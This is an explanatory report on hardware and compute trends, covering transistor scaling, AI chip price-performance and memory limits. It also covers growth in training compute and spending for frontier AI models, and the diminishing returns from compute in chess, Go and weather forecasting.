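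The number of transistors per chip doubled 21 or 22 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took on average about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. The industry could keep to two years per doubling as long as it increased its effort by about 7 percent a year. If the effort had stayed constant and the same pattern had continued, growth would have slowed gradually, with each doubling taking 14 percent longer than the last and the doubling time reaching almost four years after five doublings.

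One reply, published in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, is that the comparison is unfair to later researchers. Chips are now 32 million times as dense as in 1970, according to the reply, so the next doubling will add as much density as all the previous ones combined, and it is unsurprising that this takes more people. Measured by absolute growth, research productivity rose more than 100,000-fold over the period of the study. Both calculations are correct, but Moore's law is a claim about relative growth, so the fall in productivity is the relevant figure for predicting whether the law will continue to hold.

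### New transistor shapes, stacked chips and joined chips

Those who expect the law to continue point to changes other than shrinking transistors. In the 2 nm generation, TSMC, Intel and Samsung all use transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on every side. This reduces leakage and allows smaller transistors without a loss of performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. Intel's 18A also puts the power wires on the back of the chip, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires. TSMC will do the same with A16. Researchers are also working on stacking the two kinds of transistor that a logic circuit needs, which would essentially double density, according to Semiconductor Digest.

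A chipmaker can make each of these changes only once. The new gate came with a density gain of little more than 15 percent, and supplying power from the back of the chip adds 7 to 10 percent. Even a full doubling from stacked transistors would equal only two years of progress at the old rate. Energy efficiency gains have slowed less than density gains. TSMC reports that N2 needs 30 percent less power than N3 at the same speed, which makes it about 1.4 times as efficient. This matches the gain per generation at constant voltage in Taylor's calculation, although this generation took three years.

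Chipmakers can also put more silicon into each package. In 2022 AMD began bonding an extra layer of memory on top of some processors, which gets around the SRAM problem. TSMC joins dies side by side and measures the package in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, between 8 and 9 square centimetres. The company now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans to make one of 14 in 2028, with room for about 10 large computing dies and 20 stacks of memory. Package area would then grow 2.5-fold in two years, which would outpace Moore's law even if transistors didn't shrink. But the buyer has to pay for all the dies, supply them with power and remove their heat. Moore's original argument was also about making each transistor cheaper, which joining finished dies doesn't do.

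## Have AI chips slowed down as well?

Chips built for AI have improved much faster than the transistors inside them. Since 2023 their performance per dollar has doubled about every 1.7 years, while transistor density has been doubling about every four. Most of the difference came from specialised circuits and calculating with shorter numbers, and designers cannot repeat either step many more times. Memory, which supplies the circuits with data, has improved far more slowly.

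### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Epoch AI calculated this rate from the sales of 24 AI chips between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the money buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(n<sub>i</sub> × T<sub>i</sub>) / Σ(n<sub>i</sub> × p<sub>i</sub>),

where n<sub>i</sub> is the number of chips of type i sold, T<sub>i</sub> is the chip's peak speed in bit-operations per second, and p<sub>i</sub> is its price in 2025 dollars. The chips that buyers spend most on, which in these years were Nvidia's, therefore count for most in the average.

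The result rose from 5.6×10<sup>11</sup> to 1.4×10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second per dollar. An exponential curve fitted to all 12 quarters grows by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, but growth was very uneven. The averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for individual chips, with the value of an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. Blackwell is the generation of chips that Nvidia began selling in volume in late 2024.

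| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year, because most of the money went to one chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced the H100. The 49 percent figure therefore depends heavily on one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent.

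Performance per dollar also grew 49 percent a year over a longer period, which supports the higher figure. It rose 37-fold in the roughly nine years between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, a Blackwell chip with about 200 times the P100's performance.

The average partly reflects pricing and export rules. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturers, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit. If Nvidia cut its margin, measured price-performance would rise without any change in technology. In early 2025, about a tenth of spending went on the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to meet export rules for China and that offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. H20 sales had stopped by the end of the year, which raised the average slightly. The series ends before the memory price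 rises of 2026.

Earlier estimates of growth were lower. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use) released between 2006 and 2021. The doubling time was 2.07 years for models common in machine learning and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. These figures give no sign of a slowdown, but they don't show that progress has since sped up either, because the older study counted 32-bit operations and gave every model equal weight, regardless of how many people bought it.

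### Eighteen years of Nvidia GPUs

Sales data cover only three years, so checking the longer trend requires chip specifications. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted exponential curves to the specifications of 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.4 years |
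| Speed of 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Speed of 64-bit arithmetic | 20–40% | 2.1–3.8 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Price at launch | 15% | 5 years |
| Power | 5% | 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9 years |

Memory bandwidth is how fast data can move between the memory and the processor. The two rates for 64-bit arithmetic are for GPUs with few 64-bit circuits and GPUs with many. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real gains per dollar were a few percentage points higher. The prices are also the weakest part of the data, because large buyers negotiate privately, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar calculations.

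Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 16-bit speed grew only 36 percent a year. Much of the gap between this estimate and that of Del Sozzo and colleagues comes from how they treat matrix units, circuits that Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply small tables of numbers in one step. Epoch AI tracked these units separately from ordinary arithmetic circuits, while Del Sozzo and colleagues put both in the same series and so counted the switch to matrix units as growth. Since AI programs consist mostly of matrix multiplication, the combined series better describes what AI developers gained. But it also includes a one-time jump in the annual rate, which makes the rate a poor guide to future growth.

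### Where the gains came from

Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, divided a thousandfold gain in single-chip speed over ten years into four factors in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He extended the calculation to the B200, a Blackwell chip, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). Both measure how fast a chip can run a finished AI model.

| Source of gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 |
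|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | × 16 | × 32 |
| More complex instructions | × 12.5 | × 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing process | × 2.5 | × 3 |
| Skipping zeros | × 2 | × 2 |
| Larger chip | no gain | × 2 |
| All together | × 1,000 | × 4,800 |

The largest factor comes from using less precise numbers. In 2012 AI programs stored each number in 32 binary digits, or bits. Neural networks turned out to work with fewer bits, and chips moved to 16, 8 and finally 4. Shorter numbers need much smaller circuits. By Dally's figures, a circuit that multiplies 32-bit floating-point numbers covers 7,700 square micrometres, while one for 8-bit whole numbers covers 282, so 27 of the small circuits fit in the space of one large one.

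Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a GPU calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy used for the arithmetic. An instruction for a matrix unit does so much arithmetic at once that the overhead falls to 16 to 22 percent of that energy. Removing the remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of the total energy, so little further improvement is possible from this source.

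Smaller transistors contributed only a factor of 2.5 between the 28 nm and 5 nm nodes, close to what three generations of shrinking at constant voltage would give at a factor of 1.4 per generation. But the breakdown probably understates their importance, because smaller transistors also made room for the additional matrix units.

The remaining two factors are less impressive. Nvidia's chips can skip half the multiplications when at least two of every four numbers are zero, but many models don't meet this condition and get no benefit. The B200 is twice as large because Nvidia joined two dies, each as big as lithography machines can print, and the buyer pays for both.

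### Counting bits as well as operations

Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a simple count of operations mixes gains from better hardware with gains from less precise arithmetic. Counting bit-operations, which means multiplying the number of operations by the bits in each number, corrects for this. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both equal 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second. US export rules for AI chips use this measure, called Total Processing Performance, and Epoch AI's 49 percent figure is also based on it.

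According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the H100 of 2022 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016. That figure seems to compare 8-bit operations on the newer chip with 16-bit operations on the older one. Counting each 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one reduces the gain to about 8.5 times and the annual growth from 60 to 43 percent.

Nvidia, by contrast, promotes "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, which holds that GPUs improve far faster than Moore's law predicts. In 2024 the company supported this claim by comparing 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the B200, a thousandfold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such a comparison inflates progress and that numbers cannot keep getting shorter. Adjusting for the shorter numbers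 divides the gain by four, and excluding operations the chip skips because they involve zeros halves it again. The remaining gain, about 130-fold, is still very large.

Counting bits removes only part of the effect of precision. In Dally's breakdown, moving from 32 to 8 bits gave a factor of 16, but the correction removes only a factor of four, because circuit size falls faster than the number of bits. Nvidia's B300, from the same generation as the GB300, is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its score is over 50 percent higher at 4 bits even after the correction. The 200-fold gain over the P100 appears to use the 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the GB300 would offer perhaps 20 to 25 times the P100's value instead of 37 times, and growth would be about 40 percent a year.

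This is close to the 41 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic and the 43 percent for the H100. A fair estimate of the long-run trend, excluding most of the gain from shorter numbers, is therefore a doubling every two years. That happens to be the pace of Moore's law, but smaller transistors explain only a small part of the improvement.

### The wait for memory

All these figures are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if its circuits always have numbers to work on. Moving data can take much more energy than arithmetic. In Dally's figures, which are for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules and reading one from main memory takes 640.

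The problem is clearest when a chip runs a language model. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set by training, and writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each and runs on a single H100, whose memory delivers 3.4 trillion bytes per second. The chip must read all 70 billion bytes for each token, which takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two operations per weight, takes 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time, and doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

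Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. This helps only up to a point, because each conversation also has its own record, which takes up memory and has to be reread for every token. The problem is smaller in training and in reading a user's question, because the chip can process many tokens at once.

Arithmetic speed has long been growing faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose only 17-fold. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the ratio of 16-bit speed to bandwidth grew 32 percent a year, which would compound to about 16-fold over a decade. An older study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found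 that bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years and computing speed about every 2.3.

The memory used in AI chips has also become more expensive. These chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM dies placed next to the processor. Ma and Patterson report that the cost of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make. The cost of ordinary DRAM fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. DRAM dies are also improving more slowly. Their capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but the fourfold increase that began in 2014 will take more than ten.

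Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid the problem by keeping everything in SRAM on the processor. Language models soon grew too large for the SRAM, and both companies had to add external memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, predicts that future gains will come more from reducing data movement than from faster arithmetic.

Shorter numbers speed up memory access as well as arithmetic, since a 4-bit weight takes half as long to read as an 8-bit one. Designers have also begun to put more effort into memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's research page *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The newest hardware has therefore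 improved more for running agents than its peak speed suggests.

Software can also raise real performance without any change to the chip. Dally's 2023 talk shows that better software made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a standard set of training tests within two and a half years.

### Power and energy efficiency

The best AI chips have become faster partly by using more electricity. Nvidia's leading GPU drew 171 watts in 2007, and the B300 draws 1,100. Speed has grown much faster than power use, so efficiency has improved. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that efficiency doubles every two years.

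Dally's figures agree once they are measured the same way. He reports a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency over 12 years. Adjusting for the number of bits in each operation divides that gain by eight, and excluding operations skipped because they involve zeros then halves it. The remaining gain is about 78-fold, or 44 percent a year.

If each chip generation took two years, Dennard scaling would have improved energy efficiency by about 67 percent a year, and shrinking transistors at constant voltage would have improved it by about 18 percent. The efficiency of AI chips has improved at a rate between the two because better design has made up for part of the lost gains from transistors. Efficiency and price-performance have grown at about the same rate, according to Epoch AI, so a dollar's worth of new chips uses about as much electricity as before.

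### Which measures have slowed

AI chips showed no slowdown in price-performance or energy efficiency up to the end of 2025. Progress has stalled for single processor cores and largely stalled for transistors, but not for the hardware that AI developers buy. Memory bandwidth has also kept growing, though always more slowly, and bandwidth per dollar has barely improved.

Since the H100, Nvidia's best chips have become slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need. This was a commercial choice, because AI doesn't need such precision and Nvidia used the chip space for arithmetic on shorter numbers. AMD's best chip of 2025 is about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic.

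Whether AI chips can keep up their pace is much less certain. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt it, because shorter numbers and joined dies are short-term solutions. Four-bit numbers can be halved in length only twice more. If every other source of improvement in Dally's breakdown stopped, the manufacturing process would provide a threefold gain in 12 years, or about 10 percent a year. Dally, however, expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data. That would sustain growth of 40 percent a year for about seven years.

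## Why has the computing power used for AI grown faster than chips have improved?

AI companies spend far more on chips than they used to. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 40 to 50 percent a year. Higher spending accounts for most of the difference. Budgets can't keep growing at this rate for long, and growth in the world's supply of AI chips has already slowed.

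### How researchers estimate training compute

One way to estimate a model's training compute starts from its size. For every token of training text, the hardware performs about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The total is therefore

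6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

which matches the figure in Epoch AI's database. Another way is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they reach and the length of the run. By this method, 16,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their peak would need about 69 days to train the same model.

Many companies don't publish any of these numbers, so outsiders have to infer them from indirect evidence. Data on closed models are limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

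Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time, using only models that were among the largest when they came out. The table compares the training compute of four of the largest models with what steady growth from OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020, 3.1×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) would have produced.

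| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) | Growth of 4 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 35 | 22 | 62 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 50 | 37 | 117 |

All four fall between the two predictions. They grew a little more slowly than the fitted trend, partly because the starting point, GPT-3, was unusually large for its time.

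Growth was even faster when AI developers had spare hardware available. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, but much of this growth came from language models catching up with game-playing and image-recognition systems. Growth slowed to about fivefold a year among the largest language models in mid-2020, and had already slowed among the largest AI models of all kinds around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, while training runs above about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needed large, purpose-built clusters.

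### How much of the growth is spending?

The growth in training compute is the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in what each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, and price-performance has risen 1.49-fold, which gives

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2.

The close match with the measured fivefold growth is partly luck, because the price-performance figure begins in 2023, the training compute figure begins in 2020, and Epoch AI gives no period for the cost figure. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact years. Using the 41 percent annual improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over 18 years of Nvidia GPUs, the product is 4.9. Spending contributes 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and better chips 0.17, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

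Another way to divide the growth is by physical source: more chips, longer runs and faster chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, larger clusters have probably been the most important factor since 2018. More chips and longer runs both count as spending, because a developer who uses a cluster for twice as long pays roughly twice as much.

Of the sources of growth in training computation, longer runs will reach a limit soonest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the combined speed of the chips used in a leading training run grows about 2.4-fold a year. If the total computation per run grows fivefold a year, longer runs and fuller use of the chips account for the remaining factor of about two. If a one-month run doubled in length every year, it would take 16 months after four years, and its chips and methods would be out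 of date before it finished. Once runs stop getting longer, developers have to add hardware faster or accept slower growth in computation.

The Moore's law forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil mostly assumed a fixed budget, such as a researcher spending $1,000 on a computer every few years and getting a much better one each time. Recent AI chips have improved by 49 percent a year, so a developer with a fixed budget would wait almost six years for ten times as much compute. Because developers have also spent more, training compute has grown fivefold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 17 months. Over five years, better chips multiply training compute by about 7 and higher spending multiplies it by about 500.

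The distinction between cheaper computing and higher spending matters for forecasting because the two have different limits. Computing can keep getting cheaper for as long as engineers find improvements, and buyers don't have to spend more to benefit. Spending that rises 3.5-fold a year is soon limited by the size of the company, then of the industry and finally of the economy.

### The world's supply of AI chips

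The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. It grew about sixfold that year, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. By contrast, shipments of Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

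The 2023 growth rate could not plausibly have lasted, so the fall to a factor of 2.5 a year is better described as the end of a surge than as a decline. Improvements in price-performance account for a factor of 1.49 a year, and dividing 2.5 by 1.49 leaves growth in spending of about 70 percent a year. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure at the same rate. Better chips therefore account for over 40 percent of the growth across the industry, a much larger share than for the biggest training runs.

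Training runs can grow faster than the total supply of computing power only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power thus more than quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled. The computing power of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was probably growing faster than OpenAI's.

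The leading companies still have room to expand their share of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the chips in operation. The estimate is uncertain mainly because it depends on how long newly delivered chips take to install. Including the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, the total is probably less than half. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, run freely available models or serve smaller developers.

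That room would not last long. If a group of companies has a share s of the world's compute and grows by a factor of g a year while the world total grows by a factor of w, its share after t years is

s × (g / w)<sup>t</sup>.

In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80 percent after five. After that, their compute can grow hardly faster than chip production. Different growth rates would change the timing, but their share could never exceed 100 percent.

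Some of this concentration is already happening through rental contracts, which shift the use of existing chips between companies without adding any. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 percent in the first months of that year.

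### Claude models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that the company had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). If training compute had grown fivefold each year from GPT-4, a leading model would have used about 4×10<sup>27</sup> operations by the middle of 2026, at least 40 times as many as most of those Claude models.

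The disclosure makes the fivefold trend less certain and less informative, but doesn't refute it. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and the exceptions may be the largest models. In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's top models probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. Nesov had earlier guessed 3×10<sup>26</sup> for some models in the mid-sized Opus line, but now considered about a quarter of that more likely.

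Anthropic may also be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. xAI trained Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's published estimates.

Errors in the estimates affect the growth rate only if they have changed over time. If outsiders had overestimated the computing power used for every model by the same factor, the true figures would be lower but would have grown just as fast. Growth would be overstated if the early estimates are right, because developers still published details in 2020, but the recent ones are too high. If the estimates for 2025 were all four times too high, growth over the five years would have been about 3.8-fold a year instead of fivefold, still far faster than the improvement in chips.

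The evidence for fivefold growth in 2026 is weak. Epoch AI's published model estimates end in September 2025, and the best new evidence, from one of the two leading companies, suggests much smaller training runs than the trend implies. The fivefold figure is best read as the growth of the largest known runs up to 2025.

Anthropic's total use of compute has still grown very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. At the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, a million H100s perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three days. The final training of a model therefore uses a small part of the company's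 compute, and most of it must go to experiments and to running models for customers. Training compute has the longest record, but it has become a poor proxy for how much computing AI companies use.

### Money, electricity and chip production

According to Epoch AI, capital expenditure on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. If the leading developers had absorbed most of the supply and still wanted to quadruple their compute every year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually, even with chips improving by 49 percent a year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the world economy. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI itself greatly accelerated economic growth.

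Despite these sums, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Customers are therefore paying for a growing part of the expansion, but neither revenue nor spending can keep tripling every year.

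AI's electricity demand is rising because computing power is growing faster than chips' energy efficiency. If compute quadruples in a year and efficiency improves by 40 percent, power use nearly triples. OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. All the AI chips sold by the start of 2026 would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

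New data centres also take time to build, about two years for a gigawatt-scale site by Epoch AI's estimate, so companies have already started most of what they will be using in 2028. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the largest known site had been doubling every seven months since August 2024, a pace that Hyperion alone would not maintain.

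Chip production is currently the tightest limit. Advanced chips and memory are both scarce, and rising rental prices suggest that buyers want more computing power than they can get. New factories can eventually relieve the shortage, but they can't keep annual spending growing severalfold.

Epoch AI's forecasts differ in emphasis. In its overview of trends, it expects training compute and costs to keep growing through 2030. In its analysis of the leading companies, it expects that within a few years either growth will slow or those companies will dominate the industry. Neither forecast implies that growth would stop. If spending levelled off at $1 trillion a year, companies would still add chips every year, and each year's purchases would be more powerful than the last as long as chips kept improving.

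## What did chess, Go and scientific programs gain from more computing power?

From the 1950s to the 2010s, chess programs, weather forecasts and several other uses of computers improved at a fairly steady pace while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Each tenfold increase in compute came with roughly the same improvement, as the sceptics' formula for logarithmic returns predicts. It is harder to say how much of the improvement compute caused. In chess, where experiments can separate the effects of hardware and software, better programs have recently contributed more than faster computers.

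### Results from five fields

The main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), on which Thorstad bases his claim that performance has grown at best linearly. Thompson, Ge and Manso collected records of performance and compute in five fields and fitted the formula for logarithmic returns to each.

The performance measure for chess and Go was the Elo rating, which rises or falls with a player's results against rated opponents. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect just under 76 percent of the points, whether the two are beginners or champions. A chess master has a rating of about 2200 and a grandmaster at least 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in 2014.

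The chess data, from 1957 to 2019, come from games against humans until 2006 and from computer championships after that. The Go data begin in 1990. For weather, Thompson and colleagues used the errors in temperature forecasts by NOAA, the US weather agency. For protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of components), they used a competition that scores predictions from 0 to 100. For oil exploration, they used the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil or gas, because oil companies choose drilling sites by analysing seismic echoes on supercomputers.

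| Field | Growth in compute per year | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 Elo | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 95% | 246 Elo | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecast | 51% | error 0.33 °F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| BP's drilling success | 70% | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Weather forecasts have improved slowly relative to computing power. The average error of a three-day forecast fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew 51 percent a year over that period, or about a hundred-million-fold, so it took eight tenfold increases to roughly halve the error.

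The last two rows of the table are much weaker evidence than the others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract compute figures for only five systems. For oil, they had usable data from only one of four companies, BP. Its computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would have raised the success rate by an impossible 228 points. The formula avoids this result only because it also includes an estimate that increasing difficulty lowered the success rate by 14 points every year as easy sites ran out. Computing power and difficulty both rose steadily, so their effects are hard to separate.

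The exact shape of the curves is also uncertain. Thompson and colleagues tried a power law too, in which ten times the compute multiplies performance by a fixed factor, instead of adding a fixed amount as in a logarithmic curve. It fitted about equally well, because the factors were so close to 1 (about 1.12 for chess). The returns clearly diminish steeply, but they may not be exactly logarithmic.

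### Why looking further ahead is expensive

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Suppose it can choose between moves A and B, and its opponent has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions that the program scores as +1 and +3. After B, they lead to −5 and +9. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth +1 and B is worth −5, and the program plays A.

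To look one move further ahead, a program has to examine every possible move from each position its search has reached. If each position offers 10 moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. A hundred times the computing power therefore lets the program look only two moves further.

Programs can skip some of this work. In the example, once the program has found the reply worth −5, B must be worse than A, so the program doesn't need to examine the other reply. Regan explains that a typical chess position offers 30 to 40 moves, and that skipping replies this way cuts the effective number to about six.

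The measured gain in chess is roughly what we would expect if each extra move of search takes six times the compute. In the 1970s, the creator of the chess program Belle played versions of it against each other and found that each extra move of search added about 200 Elo, though the gain shrank beyond seven moves. At that rate, ten times the compute allows about 1.3 more moves, or roughly 260 Elo. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 Elo. IBM's engineers had expected 200 when they planned Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

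Later programs reduced the effective number of moves per position to less than two, mainly by spending less time on unpromising ones. At two moves per position, ten times the compute lets a program search 3.3 moves deeper instead of 1.3. Because better software changes how much a program gains from better hardware, it is difficult to separate their contributions.

Weather forecasting also gains slowly from more computing power. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their length, width and height takes eight times as much computing. Ten times as much computing therefore shrinks each side by a factor of only about 2.2.

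### Did more compute cause the improvement?

Growth in computing power seems to account for nearly all of the improvement in chess programs. Computing power grew 38 percent a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. At 242 Elo per order of magnitude, that predicts a gain of 34 Elo a year, and chess programs gained 37.6.

But this agreement is weak evidence of causation. When two quantities both rise in nearly straight lines, a formula fitted to them will reproduce one trend from the other, whether or not they are connected. The 88 percent of variation explained has the same weakness. Programmers were also improving their methods throughout those decades, so the share attributed to compute includes any improvement that arrived at the same time. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they count the changes in algorithms needed to use more compute as part of compute's contribution.

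In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues also tested whether larger jumps in compute came with larger jumps in performance. In chess, the gain per tenfold increase in compute fell to 93 Elo, and compute explained only 3 percent of the variation. The relationship was stronger in Go, where the gain was 209 Elo and compute explained 24 percent. For weather, the relationship remained statistically significant only for three-day forecasts, not for those of four to seven days. They note that this test is demanding because programmers may need time to take advantage of new hardware.

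Their main argument that more compute improves performance is that engineers have tested this directly. NOAA, for example, can let a forecast run for twice the usual time to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve it. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster computers, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines didn't help. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but it doesn't show how much of the historical gain was due to compute.

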